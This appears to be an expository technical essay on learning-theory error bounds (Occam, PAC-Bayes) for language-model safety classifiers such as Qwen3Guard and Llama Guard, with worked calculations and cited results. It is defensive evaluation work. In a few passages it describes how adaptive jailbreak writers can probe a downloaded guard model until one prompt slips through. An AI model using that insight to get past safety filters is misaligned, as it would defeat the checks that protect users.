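# Generalisation guarantees for safety classifiers facing adversarially chosen inputs

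## What would a guarantee for a safety classifier say?

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail or safety judge, is a program or model that labels text as harmful or acceptable. Companies that run chatbots use one to check prompts before they reach the chatbot, or answers before they reach users. Jailbreaks are inputs written to obtain harmful output despite these safeguards. Learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a finite set of examples can establish about unseen inputs, offers guarantees on how often a classifier will be wrong. The usual guarantees rest on an assumption about where future inputs come from, and people who write jailbreaks have an incentive to violate it.

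### Two ways to build a safety classifier

The older way is to train a model on labelled examples. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guard models of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, made by fine-tuning (further training) the team's general-purpose Qwen3 language models on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses. Human annotators labelled some of these. Language models generated many others from seed prompts and keywords for each category of harm in the team's policy. The team also added pairs with similar wording and opposite labels, such as requests for instructions to make a bomb and to make a cake, so that the models would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. Several Qwen models voted on how to label the unlabelled text, and their verdicts scored above 0.9 against human labels on F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful items caught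 with the share of flags that were right (1 is perfect).

The newer way is to give a language model the written policy along with each input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models built for this. OpenAI points out that a traditional classifier never sees the policy and has to infer it from examples labelled under it. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy prompt with four parts (instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and a few short examples near the boundary). The prompt can ask for a single character in reply, 0 or 1. Early testing suggested that the best prompt length is 400 to 600 tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

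The two designs overlap. Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023), for example, is a fine-tuned model, but its list of risk categories is part of its input, so developers can edit the list.

The choice of design hardly matters for the theory, because each design yields a function $h$ that takes a text and returns 1 for harmful or 0 for acceptable. Each candidate function is called a hypothesis, and the learner picks one from a set called the hypothesis class $H$. With a written policy, the language model (the backbone) stays fixed and only the policy text varies, so $H$ is a set of texts. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) treat prompts this way in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*. The set is finite but enormous, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{2500}$ policies of 500 tokens. It also contains near-duplicates that behave differently. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) warn in *Policy-as-Prompt*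 that switching from paragraphs to bullet points can change a model's verdicts, so the two layouts are different hypotheses even though a human reader would call them the same policy.

### A filter with 10,000 labelled prompts

Suppose a company wants to filter the prompts that reach its chatbot. It picks $n = 10{,}000$ prompts at random from its traffic, and annotators label each one under the company's written policy. The prompts and their labels form the labelled sample $S$. The training distribution $P$ describes how likely the traffic is to yield each prompt.

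The draws are independent if the choice of one prompt does not affect the choice of the next. Prompts picked at random from a large log come close to that, but using every prompt from one afternoon does not, since a single user may have sent forty variants of the same question.

Write $y(x)$ for the correct label of prompt $x$. The company would like to know the error rate of its filter under $P$,

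$$\mathrm{err}_P(h) = \Pr_{x \sim P}\,[\,h(x) \neq y(x)\,],$$

and cannot observe it. What it can observe is the training error $\mathrm{err}_S(h)$, the share of the 10,000 labelled prompts that the filter gets wrong.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 labelled prompts are harmful, and the filter passes 80 of these and blocks 120 of the 9,000 acceptable ones. Its training error is then 200 in 10,000, or 2%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable prompts it blocks, is 1.3%. Its miss rate, the share of harmful prompts it passes, is 8%, four times the training error.

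Most guarantees are about the overall error rate, which can be low even when a filter misses many harmful prompts. If a tenth of the traffic is harmful, a filter with an error rate of 5% could be missing half of all harmful prompts. A company that cares mainly about misses should ask for a guarantee over harmful prompts alone. Only the 1,000 harmful prompts in its sample of 10,000 would count towards that guarantee.

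### The form of the guarantee

Nearly all the guarantees that learning theory offers here have the same shape. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}_P(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}_S(h) + \text{a term for complexity}.$$

The number on the right is a certificate, which is an upper limit on the error rate. The company can compute it from its sample. The complexity term decreases as $n$ grows and increases with the size of $H$ or the length of the description needed to specify $h$. Its exact form comes from a counting argument over the candidates. If the term were 3 percentage points in the example, the certificate would be 5%.

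The words "every $h$ in $H$" matter because the company chooses its filter after looking at the labels, perhaps after trying hundreds of policy wordings on them. A statement about one filter named in advance would not cover a filter chosen this way. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) makes the same distinction for prompts. A prompt fixed without using the sample counts as part of the machinery and adds nothing to the complexity term, whereas a prompt selected using the sample is a learned hypothesis, and the guarantee must account for its length. The company could also hold back some labelled prompts, choose its filter without them and then test it on them. The guarantee would then need no term for the size of $H$, but the company would have fewer examples to learn from and would still be relying on $P$.

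A bound can be true but too loose to be useful. Madras and colleagues call a bound vacuous when the limit it sets is trivial, such as an error rate above 100%. A bound has to be much lower than that to be useful in practice. In the example, a tenth of the prompts are harmful and all of them get through if there is no filter, which gives an error rate of about 10%. A guarantee that the filter's error rate is at most 15% would be non-vacuous, but it would not show that the filter is better than having no filter.

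A learning problem is realisable if some hypothesis in $H$ labels every input correctly. Some of the neatest theorems assume this, but there is little reason to expect it of safety labels because, as Palla and colleagues note, annotators disagree about how to label particular content. Without realisability, a learner can only aim for an error rate close to that of the best hypothesis in $H$, however high that rate is.

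### What is random and what is fixed

The probability $1-\delta$, called the confidence, refers to the random draw of the 10,000 prompts, not to whether the filter will get the next prompt right. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of an island where 70% of papayas are tasty. There is still a small chance that every papaya in the sample is bad, and a learner with that sample will conclude that papayas are never tasty. The term $\delta$ allows for such samples. If a hundred companies each drew their own sample and computed a certificate at $\delta = 0.05$, one would expect at most five of the certificates to be false.

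The sample can also miss rare kinds of harmful prompt. If one kind makes up one in 10,000 prompts in the company's traffic, the chance that the sample of 10,000 contains no example of it is $(1 - 1/10{,}000)^{10{,}000}$, about 37%. The filter may then mislabel every prompt of this kind and the certificate will still be true, because these errors add only 0.01 percentage points to the error rate.

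The sample is random, so the filter that the company picks and that filter's error rate are random too. The distribution $P$, the correct labels and the class $H$ are fixed. When the classifier judges a chatbot's answers, its inputs are pairs of a prompt and a response, so more has to stay fixed. Lamb and colleagues require the chatbot weights, the procedure for generating text, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the distribution of user prompts to be the same at certification and in use.

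$P$ can contain attacks. Egida, one of the datasets that Lamb and colleagues certify against, consists of jailbreak attempts. But $P$ must not depend on $h$. Someone who tries prompts until one gets through is choosing inputs that depend on the filter, so no distribution fixed before training describes what that person will send.

### Four kinds of input

How much a guarantee is worth therefore depends on how the next input comes about. There are four cases to keep apart.

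1. Fresh draws from $P$ are ordinary future traffic, from the same source as the labelled sample.
2. Draws from another distribution $Q$ also arrive at random, but from a different source, such as the population of prompts that jailbreak writers submit (the attack distribution).
3. With permitted rewrites of draws from $P$, chance supplies the original prompt and an attacker then replaces it with whichever version the agreed rules allow, for instance a translation or a swap of synonyms.
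4. With arbitrary inputs chosen by someone who knows the classifier, chance plays no part, and the attacker may submit any text whatever after studying $h$.

If $Q$ does not change, the company can repair the damage by labelling a sample from $Q$ and computing a new certificate. Lamb and colleagues observe that computing the certificate for an existing filter requires one pass over the new sample. The problem is harder if attackers change their methods after the company has computed the new certificate.

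When an attacker can rewrite inputs, a guarantee would bound the robust error, which is the probability that an input drawn from $P$ has at least one permitted rewrite that the classifier mislabels. The permitted rewrites must be specified in advance, and each must preserve the correct label, as translating a request for bomb-making instructions does. The attacker changes only the inputs given to the trained classifier. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) distinguishes this problem from learning on a training set that an adversary has tampered with.

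The Qwen Team released its guard models for anyone to download, so an informed attacker can test prompts against a private copy for weeks and then send the single one that works. An error rate is an average over a distribution of inputs, and this attacker's prompt isn't drawn from one. A guarantee therefore has to be about something else, such as whether the classifier mislabels any input at all or how many mistakes it will ever make in total.

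### The correct label has to stay put

All these guarantees assume that each input has a correct label that does not change. Lamb and colleagues write the label as a deterministic function of the prompt and the response. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook allows an input's label to be probabilistic, which leaves room for annotators who disagree, but the probabilities must stay fixed.

A new policy breaks this without changing any prompt. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for content moderation, gives each of 2,000 texts a separate correct label under each of four rule sets, which allow whatever they do not forbid. The rules for shopping reviews forbid all insults, while those for live chat at esports events forbid insults about gender but allow others. An insult about someone's profession therefore violates the first set of rules but not the second, so a classifier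 that sees only the text must get one of the two labels wrong.

A safety classifier's error rate is defined only relative to a policy on what counts as unsafe. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or policy, and users can count it as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). On OpenAI's moderation test set, the 8-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 68.8 out of 100 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. On Aegis, another set of labelled prompts, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The people who labelled the two sets probably drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes this problem.

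One remedy is to treat the policy as part of the input, so that each pair of policy and text has a fixed correct label. A policy unlike those in the sample is then a draw from a different distribution $Q$, so the difficulty remains as distribution shift. The remedy also helps only if the classifier uses the policy text. *LPG* (2026) reports a test of this that deletes from the policy just the rule that a harmful text violates, which flips the correct label to safe, and checks whether the verdict flips too. The verdict flipped in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, in 82% when that model reasoned step by step first, and in only 36% for DynaGuard-8B, a model specialised for guardrail work. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies a similar test to images and gives credit only when a model labels the same image correctly under both policies.

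If the policy changes but the filter stays the same, the old certificate still gives a weaker bound. When the revision changes the correct label of a share $s$ of the traffic, the filter's error rate under the new labels is at most its old error rate plus $s$. For example, if the old certificate bounds the error rate at 5% and the revision changes the labels of 4% of prompts, the new bound is 9%. The company needs to know $s$ to use this bound. Palla and colleagues remark that relabelling old data after a revision is often impractical, but relabelling a random few hundred of the 10,000 prompts would be enough to estimate $s$, with a margin of error.

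## Why does a short rule set earn an error bound on unseen inputs?

We can bound a short rule set's error on unseen inputs because there are few short rule sets. A filter with a high error rate can do well on 10,000 labelled prompts only by luck, and when there are few candidates, it is unlikely that any of them will do so. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth (1987) formalised this idea in *Occam's razor*. They proved that any efficient method for finding a nearly shortest rule that fits the observations is also an efficient learning algorithm, meaning that its rules predict well on new inputs. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives a version that allows for training errors, first for a single filter and then for many.

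### One filter fixed in advance

Take a filter $h$ that the company chose without looking at its sample, and write $p$ for its error rate $\mathrm{err}_P(h)$. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if $h$ mislabels the $i$-th sampled prompt and 0 otherwise, so the training error is the average of the $Z_i$. The danger is a sample that makes the filter look better than it is by some margin $\varepsilon$. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity reaches a level $a$ with probability at most its mean divided by $a$) limits the chance of this. For any $\lambda > 0$,

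$$\Pr[\,\mathrm{err}_S(h) \le p - \varepsilon\,] \;\le\; e^{\lambda n (p-\varepsilon)}\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-\lambda (Z_1 + \dots + Z_n)}\right].$$

Everything that the proof assumes about the data goes into the next two lines:

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-\lambda (Z_1 + \dots + Z_n)}\right] = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-\lambda Z_i}\right] \qquad (1)$$

$$\phantom{\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-\lambda (Z_1 + \dots + Z_n)}\right]} = \left(1 - p + p\,e^{-\lambda}\right)^n \qquad (2)$$

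Line (1) uses independence, which makes the mean of a product equal to the product of the means. Line (2) uses the fact that every sampled prompt comes from $P$, the same distribution that defines $p$. Choosing the best $\lambda$ and simplifying gives Hoeffding's inequality,

$$\Pr[\,\mathrm{err}_P(h) \ge \mathrm{err}_S(h) + \varepsilon\,] \;\le\; e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ gives a margin of $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. For a classifier fixed in advance and checked on $n = 10{,}000$ held-out prompts, with $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points.

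### Many candidates and one sample

Now suppose the company drafts 1,000 policy wordings and keeps the one with the fewest errors on the sample. Each wording has up to a 5% chance of having an error rate on the sample at least 1.2 points below its true error rate. On average, up to 50 wordings could look this much better than they are, and choosing the lowest error rate on the sample favours them.

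The union bound deals with this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With $M$ candidates, the chance that any of them misleads the company by $\varepsilon$ is at most $M e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, and setting this equal to $\delta$ gives a gap of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The gap is 2.2 points for 1,000 wordings and 2.9 for a million. All the candidates are tested on the same 10,000 prompts, so their errors are correlated, but the bound still holds because adding up probabilities doesn't require the candidates to be independent. This step also doesn't depend on where the prompts came from.

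The error bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that making a class a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to the complexity term. Even so, the $10^{2500}$ possible policies of 500 tokens are too many for a useful bound, because the bound for that class allows a gap of 54 points between the error on training examples and the error on unseen inputs.

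### Shorter descriptions get larger weights

The union bound above splits $\delta$ equally among the candidates, but an unequal split works too. If each $h$ has a weight $w(h)$, the weights sum to at most 1, and $h$ is allowed a failure probability of $\delta\, w(h)$, then the total is still at most $\delta$. Hoeffding's inequality then gives $h$ a gap of $\sqrt{(\ln(1/w(h)) + \ln(1/\delta))/(2n)}$, which is smaller for candidates with larger weights. Langford stresses that the weights must be fixed before anyone sees the training examples.

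One way to choose weights is to choose a code. Write each candidate as a string of bits such that no string is the beginning of another, so that a reader always knows where a description ends. If $k(h)$ is the length of the string for $h$, Kraft's inequality states that

$$\sum_{h} 2^{-k(h)} \;\le\; 1.$$

If we flip a fair coin repeatedly, the first $k$ flips match a particular string of $k$ bits with probability $2^{-k}$. No string is the start of another, so the flips can match at most one of them, and the probabilities add up to at most 1.

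The weights $w(h) = 2^{-k(h)}$ are therefore allowed, and $\ln(1/w(h))$ becomes $k \ln 2$. The result is the Occam bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}_P(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The condition on the strings is necessary because there are $2^k$ strings of length $k$. If every string were a description, the weights at each length would sum to 1 and the total over all lengths would be infinite. An ordinary computer file doesn't meet the condition, but it does with its length put in front. With the code Lamb and colleagues use for this, a 200-bit file takes 214 bits.

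A decision list of ten rules can fit into 200 bits. Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* (1994) analyses this type of rule set, in which the classifier goes through the rules in order and gives the verdict of the first one that applies. Suppose the company has fixed 256 yes/no questions about a prompt, such as whether it names a toxic substance. Each rule requires particular answers to two of the questions, and a prompt that matches no rule counts as acceptable. Picking a question takes 8 bits and giving the required answer takes 1, so two conditions take 18 bits. One more bit gives the verdict, and another indicates whether a further rule follows. Each rule therefore takes 20 bits, and ten rules take 200.

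For this rule set, $k \ln 2$ is 138.6 and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is 3.0, so the gap is $\sqrt{141.6/20{,}000}$, or about 8.4 percentage points. An eleventh rule would add 20 bits and widen the gap by 0.4 points. It would lower the error bound only if it corrected errors on more than 40 of the 10,000 training prompts.

Structural risk minimisation makes this trade-off by choosing the classifier with the lowest sum of training error and complexity term. Langford cautions that choosing the classifier with the lowest bound improves the worst-case guarantee but may not reduce the actual error rate.

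### Rule sets with no training errors

The bound is much better for a rule set that gets every training prompt right. Let

$$\varepsilon_h = \frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

and consider a rule set $h$ whose error rate is above $\varepsilon_h$. It labels one draw from $P$ correctly with probability below $1 - \varepsilon_h$, so the chance that it labels all $n$ correctly is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon_h)^n \;\le\; e^{-n\varepsilon_h} \;=\; 2^{-k}\,\delta.$$

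A rule set $h$ with an error rate above $\varepsilon_h$ has probability at most $(1-\varepsilon_h)^n$ of making no errors on $n$ training examples. By Kraft's inequality, these probabilities sum to at most $\delta$ over all rule sets. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule set without training errors has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon_h$, which is about 1.4% for a 200-bit rule set. The assumptions about the data are again needed only for the term $(1-\varepsilon_h)^n$. The factor $1-\varepsilon_h$ requires draws from $P$, and raising it to the power $n$ requires the draws to be independent.

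Finding a rule set that fits the examples can be easy. Kearns and Vazirani give a greedy procedure for decision lists. At each step, it finds a condition that holds for at least one remaining example, where all the remaining examples that meet the condition have the same label. It adds the condition and that label to the list, removes those examples and repeats. This always succeeds if some decision list labels every example correctly. Finding the shortest rule set that fits is often computationally hard, but the theorem of Blumer and colleagues requires only a nearly shortest one.

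The gap shrinks like $1/n$ here and like $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the general bound because low error rates are easier to measure. Over samples of 10,000, the training error of a fixed filter that is wrong half the time typically varies by about 0.5 points, and that of a filter wrong 1% of the time by about 0.1 points. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the larger variation whatever the error rate. Langford also gives a sharper version that skips the last simplification in the proof. It replaces the square root with the condition

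$$\mathrm{kl}(\mathrm{err}_S(h)\,\|\,\mathrm{err}_P(h)) \le \frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

whenever the error rate exceeds the training error, and a computer can solve this for the largest error rate allowed.

If the filter with a training error of 2% is a 200-bit rule set, the square-root bound guarantees an error rate of at most 10.4%, which is no better than the 10% error rate without a filter. The sharper bound guarantees at most 5.3%. The table gives the figures for $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, using the sharper bound in the third column.

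| Classifier | Gap from the square-root bound | Certificate with 2% observed errors | Certificate with no observed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, checked on held-out prompts | 1.2 points | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| 200-bit rule set, chosen on the same prompts | 8.4 points | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| 2,000-bit rule set, chosen on the same prompts | 26.4 points | 18.8% | 13.9% |

### Why not just hold back a test set?

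The held-out test gives a clearly tighter bound, but the Occam bound lets the company use all 10,000 prompts both to choose the classifier and to certify it. Lamb and colleagues give this as a reason to use such bounds for safety judges, since labelled safety data can be scarce. They add that a held-out certificate depends only on the observed error and the number of examples, so it doesn't show which properties of a classifier are associated with a low error rate.

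Suppose the alternative to the Occam bound is to hold back a fifth of the 10,000 prompts for testing, and that the observed error is the same either way. A test on those 2,000 prompts has a gap of 2.7 points. The Occam bound on all 10,000 has a smaller gap only if the classifier's description is at most 17 bits long, enough to pick one of about 131,000 equally weighted candidates. This limit is the same for any $n$ because both gaps shrink at the same rate. A 200-bit rule set is well over the limit, so the case for certifying it with the Occam bound depends on how much the extra 2,000 training prompts improve it.

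Langford compared the two methods on public datasets, using decision trees and holding back 20% of the data for the test. The Occam bound gave useful limits on the error rate for every dataset and was sometimes the tighter bound on the smaller ones. Langford also notes that for some learning problems, training on the held-back examples would have cut the error rate from 50% to zero.

The methods can also be combined. The 1.2-point gap from a held-out set applies to only one classifier. If the company tests 300 wordings on that set and keeps the best, the set has become a training set, though for a very small class of classifiers. Recording which of the 300 candidates won takes 9 bits, which increases the gap from 1.2 to 2.1 points. This calculation assumes the company wrote all 300 wordings before seeing any results. If it wrote each one after studying the mistakes of the last, 9 bits is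 too few because the list was not fixed in advance. The description must then include the wording itself or, in a scheme that Langford describes, the data-dependent choices that led to it.

### PAC-Bayes: certifying a distribution over classifiers

The Occam bound applies only to classifiers with finite descriptions. A neural network's weights are in theory real numbers, and no code can give every real number a finite description. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct") avoid this problem by giving a guarantee for a distribution over classifiers.

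Before seeing the data, the company fixes a prior $\pi$, a weighting of the hypotheses. Afterwards it chooses any distribution $\rho$ it likes, called the posterior, and the classifier draws a fresh $h$ from $\rho$ for each input. McAllester's theorem of 1999 covers every such choice at once. In the form given by Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, it states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $\rho$,

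$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}[\mathrm{err}_P(h)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}[\mathrm{err}_S(h)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(n/\delta) + 2}{2n-1}}.$$

The KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}[\ln(\rho(h)/\pi(h))]$, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior, and is zero if they are the same. If $\rho$ puts all its weight on a single $h$, the divergence equals $\ln(1/\pi(h))$, which is $k \ln 2$ for a prior weight of $2^{-k}$. This gives a slightly looser form of the Occam bound, with a gap of 8.7 points for the 200-bit rule set.

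The theorem helps when many classifiers do about equally well. Suppose $2^{20}$ of the 200-bit rule sets, about a million, have the same low training error, and $\rho$ picks among them evenly. The KL term falls from $200 \ln 2$ to $180 \ln 2$, because the company has used the sample only to locate the group. Spreading $\rho$ over many classifiers also keeps the KL term finite when the weights are real-valued. If the prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the posterior has the same shape but is centred at a distance $\mu$ from the origin, then the KL term is $\mu^2/2$, however many weights there are.

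The proof replaces the union bound with an average. For any fixed $h$, lines (1) and (2) imply that $e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(\mathrm{err}_S(h)\|\mathrm{err}_P(h))}$ has mean at most $n+1$ over random samples. Averaging over $\pi$ preserves this bound because $\pi$ does not depend on the sample. By Markov's inequality, the average over $\pi$ is at most $(n+1)/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Moving from $\pi$ to $\rho$ adds at most $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$ to the logarithm, which gives the sharper version that Langford proves, with $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln((n+1)/\delta)$ in the numerator.

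A certificate for a randomised classifier doesn't automatically cover the single classifier that a company would deploy. Lamb and colleagues avoid the problem by putting all of $\rho$ on one compressed model, so their KL term is again a description length.

### Two other measures of simplicity

For infinite classes, the VC dimension replaces $\ln M$ in the bound. It is the largest number $d$ of inputs that a class can label in every possible way, and the gap is then at most a constant times $\sqrt{(d + \ln(1/\delta))/n}$. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues extended their theory to such classes in 1989. The number of adjustable parameters can be a poor guide to $d$. For example, Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, cites the class of sine curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which has one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

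Sample compression, which goes back to Littlestone and Warmuth in 1986, applies when a few of the training examples determine the whole classifier. For example, a policy prompt might be blank except for 20 labelled examples copied from the sample in a fixed order. The other 9,980 prompts played no part in the classifier, so they can serve as a test set once a union bound over the possible choices corrects for the company having chosen which 20 to copy. Specifying 20 prompts out of 10,000 takes about 205 bits, so the gap is 8.8 points, close to that of the 200-bit rule set. The bound requires a fixed procedure that turns examples into a classifier, but no prior over classifiers.

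### Are short rules more likely to be true?

The derivation of the Occam bound uses a union bound, which counts candidate rules and would work equally well for any other set of the same size, so it doesn't show that simple rules tend to be correct. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann argued in 2020 that an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which considers only the most complex hypotheses, would therefore do just as well. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that there may be no most complex hypotheses, since descriptions can grow without limit. They still agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to believe simple rules. They see its value as practical, because someone who knows little about the problem can start with the shortest rules and allow longer ones until something fits.

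Sterkenburg defends a preference for simplicity on similar grounds, arguing that a guarantee requires it. This seems right. Simple rules may also often be good ones in a particular field, but that is a claim about the field and would need its own evidence. Yang and colleagues note that two rules that fit the sample and have similar lengths can receive comparable guarantees and still disagree on inputs outside the training distribution.

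A rule's length also depends on the code used to describe it. Someone can legitimately design a code that gives any chosen rule a one-bit description, as long as they do so before seeing the data. Suppose the company waits for its sample, builds a filter that blocks exactly the 1,000 harmful prompts in it and passes everything else, and then adopts a code that describes this filter as "1". The filter makes no training errors, so the formula gives an error rate of at most 0.04%. But the filter will miss nearly every new harmful prompt, so its actual error rate will be close to 10%. With a code fixed beforehand, the company would have had to spell out the 1,000 prompts, which would take about 830,000 bits at 50 tokens per prompt, and the bound would be vacuous.

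### Must long rules generalise badly?

The bound is an upper limit, so the actual error rate may be low even when the bound is high. For example, adding a thousand bits of comments to the ten-rule list would raise its bound without changing how it classifies any input. Shalizi argues against treating these results as a proof of Occam's razor in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010).

The largest Qwen3Guard model, for example, takes up about 128 billion bits at 16 bits per parameter and was trained on 1.19 million examples, so the Occam bound for its full set of weights is vacuous. The model still did well on Aegis in strict mode. A company that downloads the three Qwen3Guard models and then draws its own sample to choose between them can use a different code that gives each model a weight of one third. The gap for whichever model it picks is 1.4 points.

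Langford proves that, in one sense, the Occam bound can't be improved. For any weights, sample size and $\delta$, there is a learning problem in which some classifier reaches or exceeds its limit with probability at least $\delta - \delta^2$, which is almost the $\delta$ that the theorem allows. So no formula that uses only the training error, the weight, $n$ and $\delta$ can do much better on every problem. A formula that uses more information can do better. For instance, if all the candidates were the same function under different names, the 1.2-point gap of the held-out test would apply to each, however long its description.

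## How tight are these bounds for current language-model classifiers?

Lamb and colleagues prove upper bounds of 17% to 40% on the error rates of language-model safety classifiers, depending mostly on how many labelled examples they have. They keep the bounds this low by counting only the part of the classifier learned from the sample. Earlier work did the same with prompts, where the learned part is text.

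### A language model as the prior

The Occam bound requires a prior weight for every prompt, and equal weights would put almost all of the total on gibberish. Akinwande and colleagues instead took the weights from a language model, which gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of a prompt's tokens gives its prior weight $\pi(h)$. For a single prompt, the KL term is then $-\ln \pi(h)$, the prompt's negative log-likelihood in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

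They tested this on images with CLIP, a model that compares images with text. The user writes one prompt per class, such as "This is a dog", and CLIP puts each image in the class whose prompt matches it best. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, hand-written prompts had a training error of 24.3% and a test error (on images not used to choose the prompts) of 25.6%. Weighting all prompts equally gave an upper bound of 44.8% on the test error. Using the language model LLaMA-7B as the prior lowered the bound to 31.9%, about 6 points above the test error. The earlier ImageNet bounds they list, for priors fixed without the data, were 93% or higher.

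The results were much weaker with few labels. With 20 images for each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, another image collection, an automated search found prompts with a test error of 13.8% and a bound of 63.4%. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features had a test error of only 3.8%, but its bound was a useless 259% because its real-valued weights can't be described as briefly as a prompt.

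### "Is this hate speech?"

Madras and colleagues applied the method to a task much closer to safety classification, with only a few hundred labels. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, classified online comments as hate speech or not. An automated search repeatedly edited the prompt to minimise the training error in some runs and the error bound in others.

They also improved the prior by giving the language model a short introduction, stating that a prompt for detecting hate speech would follow, before it scored each prompt. This reduced the description length of "Does this input contain hate speech?" from 39.6 nats to 26.9. They wrote the introduction by hand, so it adds nothing to that length. They also tried an introduction learned from earlier results. Their theorem allows this if they learn the introduction from one part of the sample and compute the bound only on the rest.

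With the hand-written introduction, the two kinds of search produced very different prompts. Minimising the bound gave "Is this hate speech?", while the search that minimised training error gave a 30-word question that listed race, religion and other characteristics and asked about intent to cause harm.

| | "Is this hate speech?" | 30-word question |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | -17.4 | -83.3 |
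| Training error | 13.1% | 8.7% |
| Test error | 11.2% | 14.1% |
| Limit at 90% confidence | 46.8% | 163% |
| Limit recalculated for 160 examples | 46.8% | 95.3% |

The longer prompt is more predictable per word, at 2.8 nats against 4.4, but it has 30 words instead of 4, so its total is 66 nats higher. Spread over only 160 examples, that total would give a bound of about 55% even with no training errors. The reported bound is higher, at 163%, because the search used fewer examples on this prompt, about 80 judging by the formula.

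The longer prompt also did worse on the test set, as one would expect if the search had overfitted. The 95% confidence intervals for the test errors overlap, though, so the experiment doesn't establish this.

There is a small discrepancy in the reported limits. Writing $C = -\ln\pi(h) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)$, the bound that Madras and colleagues print is

$$\mathrm{err}_P(h) \le \mathrm{err}_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{err}_S(h)\,C}{n}} + \frac{2C}{n}.$$

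For "Is this hate speech?", the bound is 61%. The formula gives the reported 46.8% only if its last term is $C/n$. The conclusion still holds, because the sharper kl bound with the same $C$ gives 37%. Madras and colleagues say that 46.8% may not be low enough to be useful.

These figures give a rough estimate for a real moderation policy. Suppose the company with 10,000 labelled prompts uses them to choose a 400-word policy. At 2.8 nats per word, the policy takes about 1,100 nats to encode. If its training error is 2%, the kl bound guarantees only that its error rate is below about 16%, which is higher than the 10% the company would get with no filter.

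The company can get a much lower limit by writing the policy before it looks at the sample and using the sample only to choose an amendment, because only the amendment then counts towards the limit. A 20-word amendment takes about 56 nats to encode, plus a few more to specify where it goes, and the limit falls to about 4%.

### Shrinking what fine-tuning learns

Lamb and colleagues do the equivalent with a model's weights. They start from five guard models: Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the three sizes of Qwen3Guard. They freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, called an adapter, for each of four labelled datasets. They then compress the adapter and compute a certificate from its compressed length and its error on the training examples.

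The standard adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix $W_0$ in the model and trains only the thin matrices. These are a small fraction of the model, but the compressed descriptions still take between 0.8 and 28 million bits on BeaverTails, the largest dataset.

A more recent design, TinyLoRA, trains far fewer numbers. In its smallest form it changes each weight matrix in layer $\ell$ of the model to

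$$W = W_0 + v_\ell\, U \Sigma P V^{\top}.$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a standard decomposition of $W_0$, and $P$ is a random matrix generated from a seed. Training sets only $v_\ell$, a single number shared by all the weight matrices in the layer. Llama Guard 3 8B has 32 layers, so its adapter has 32 trained numbers.

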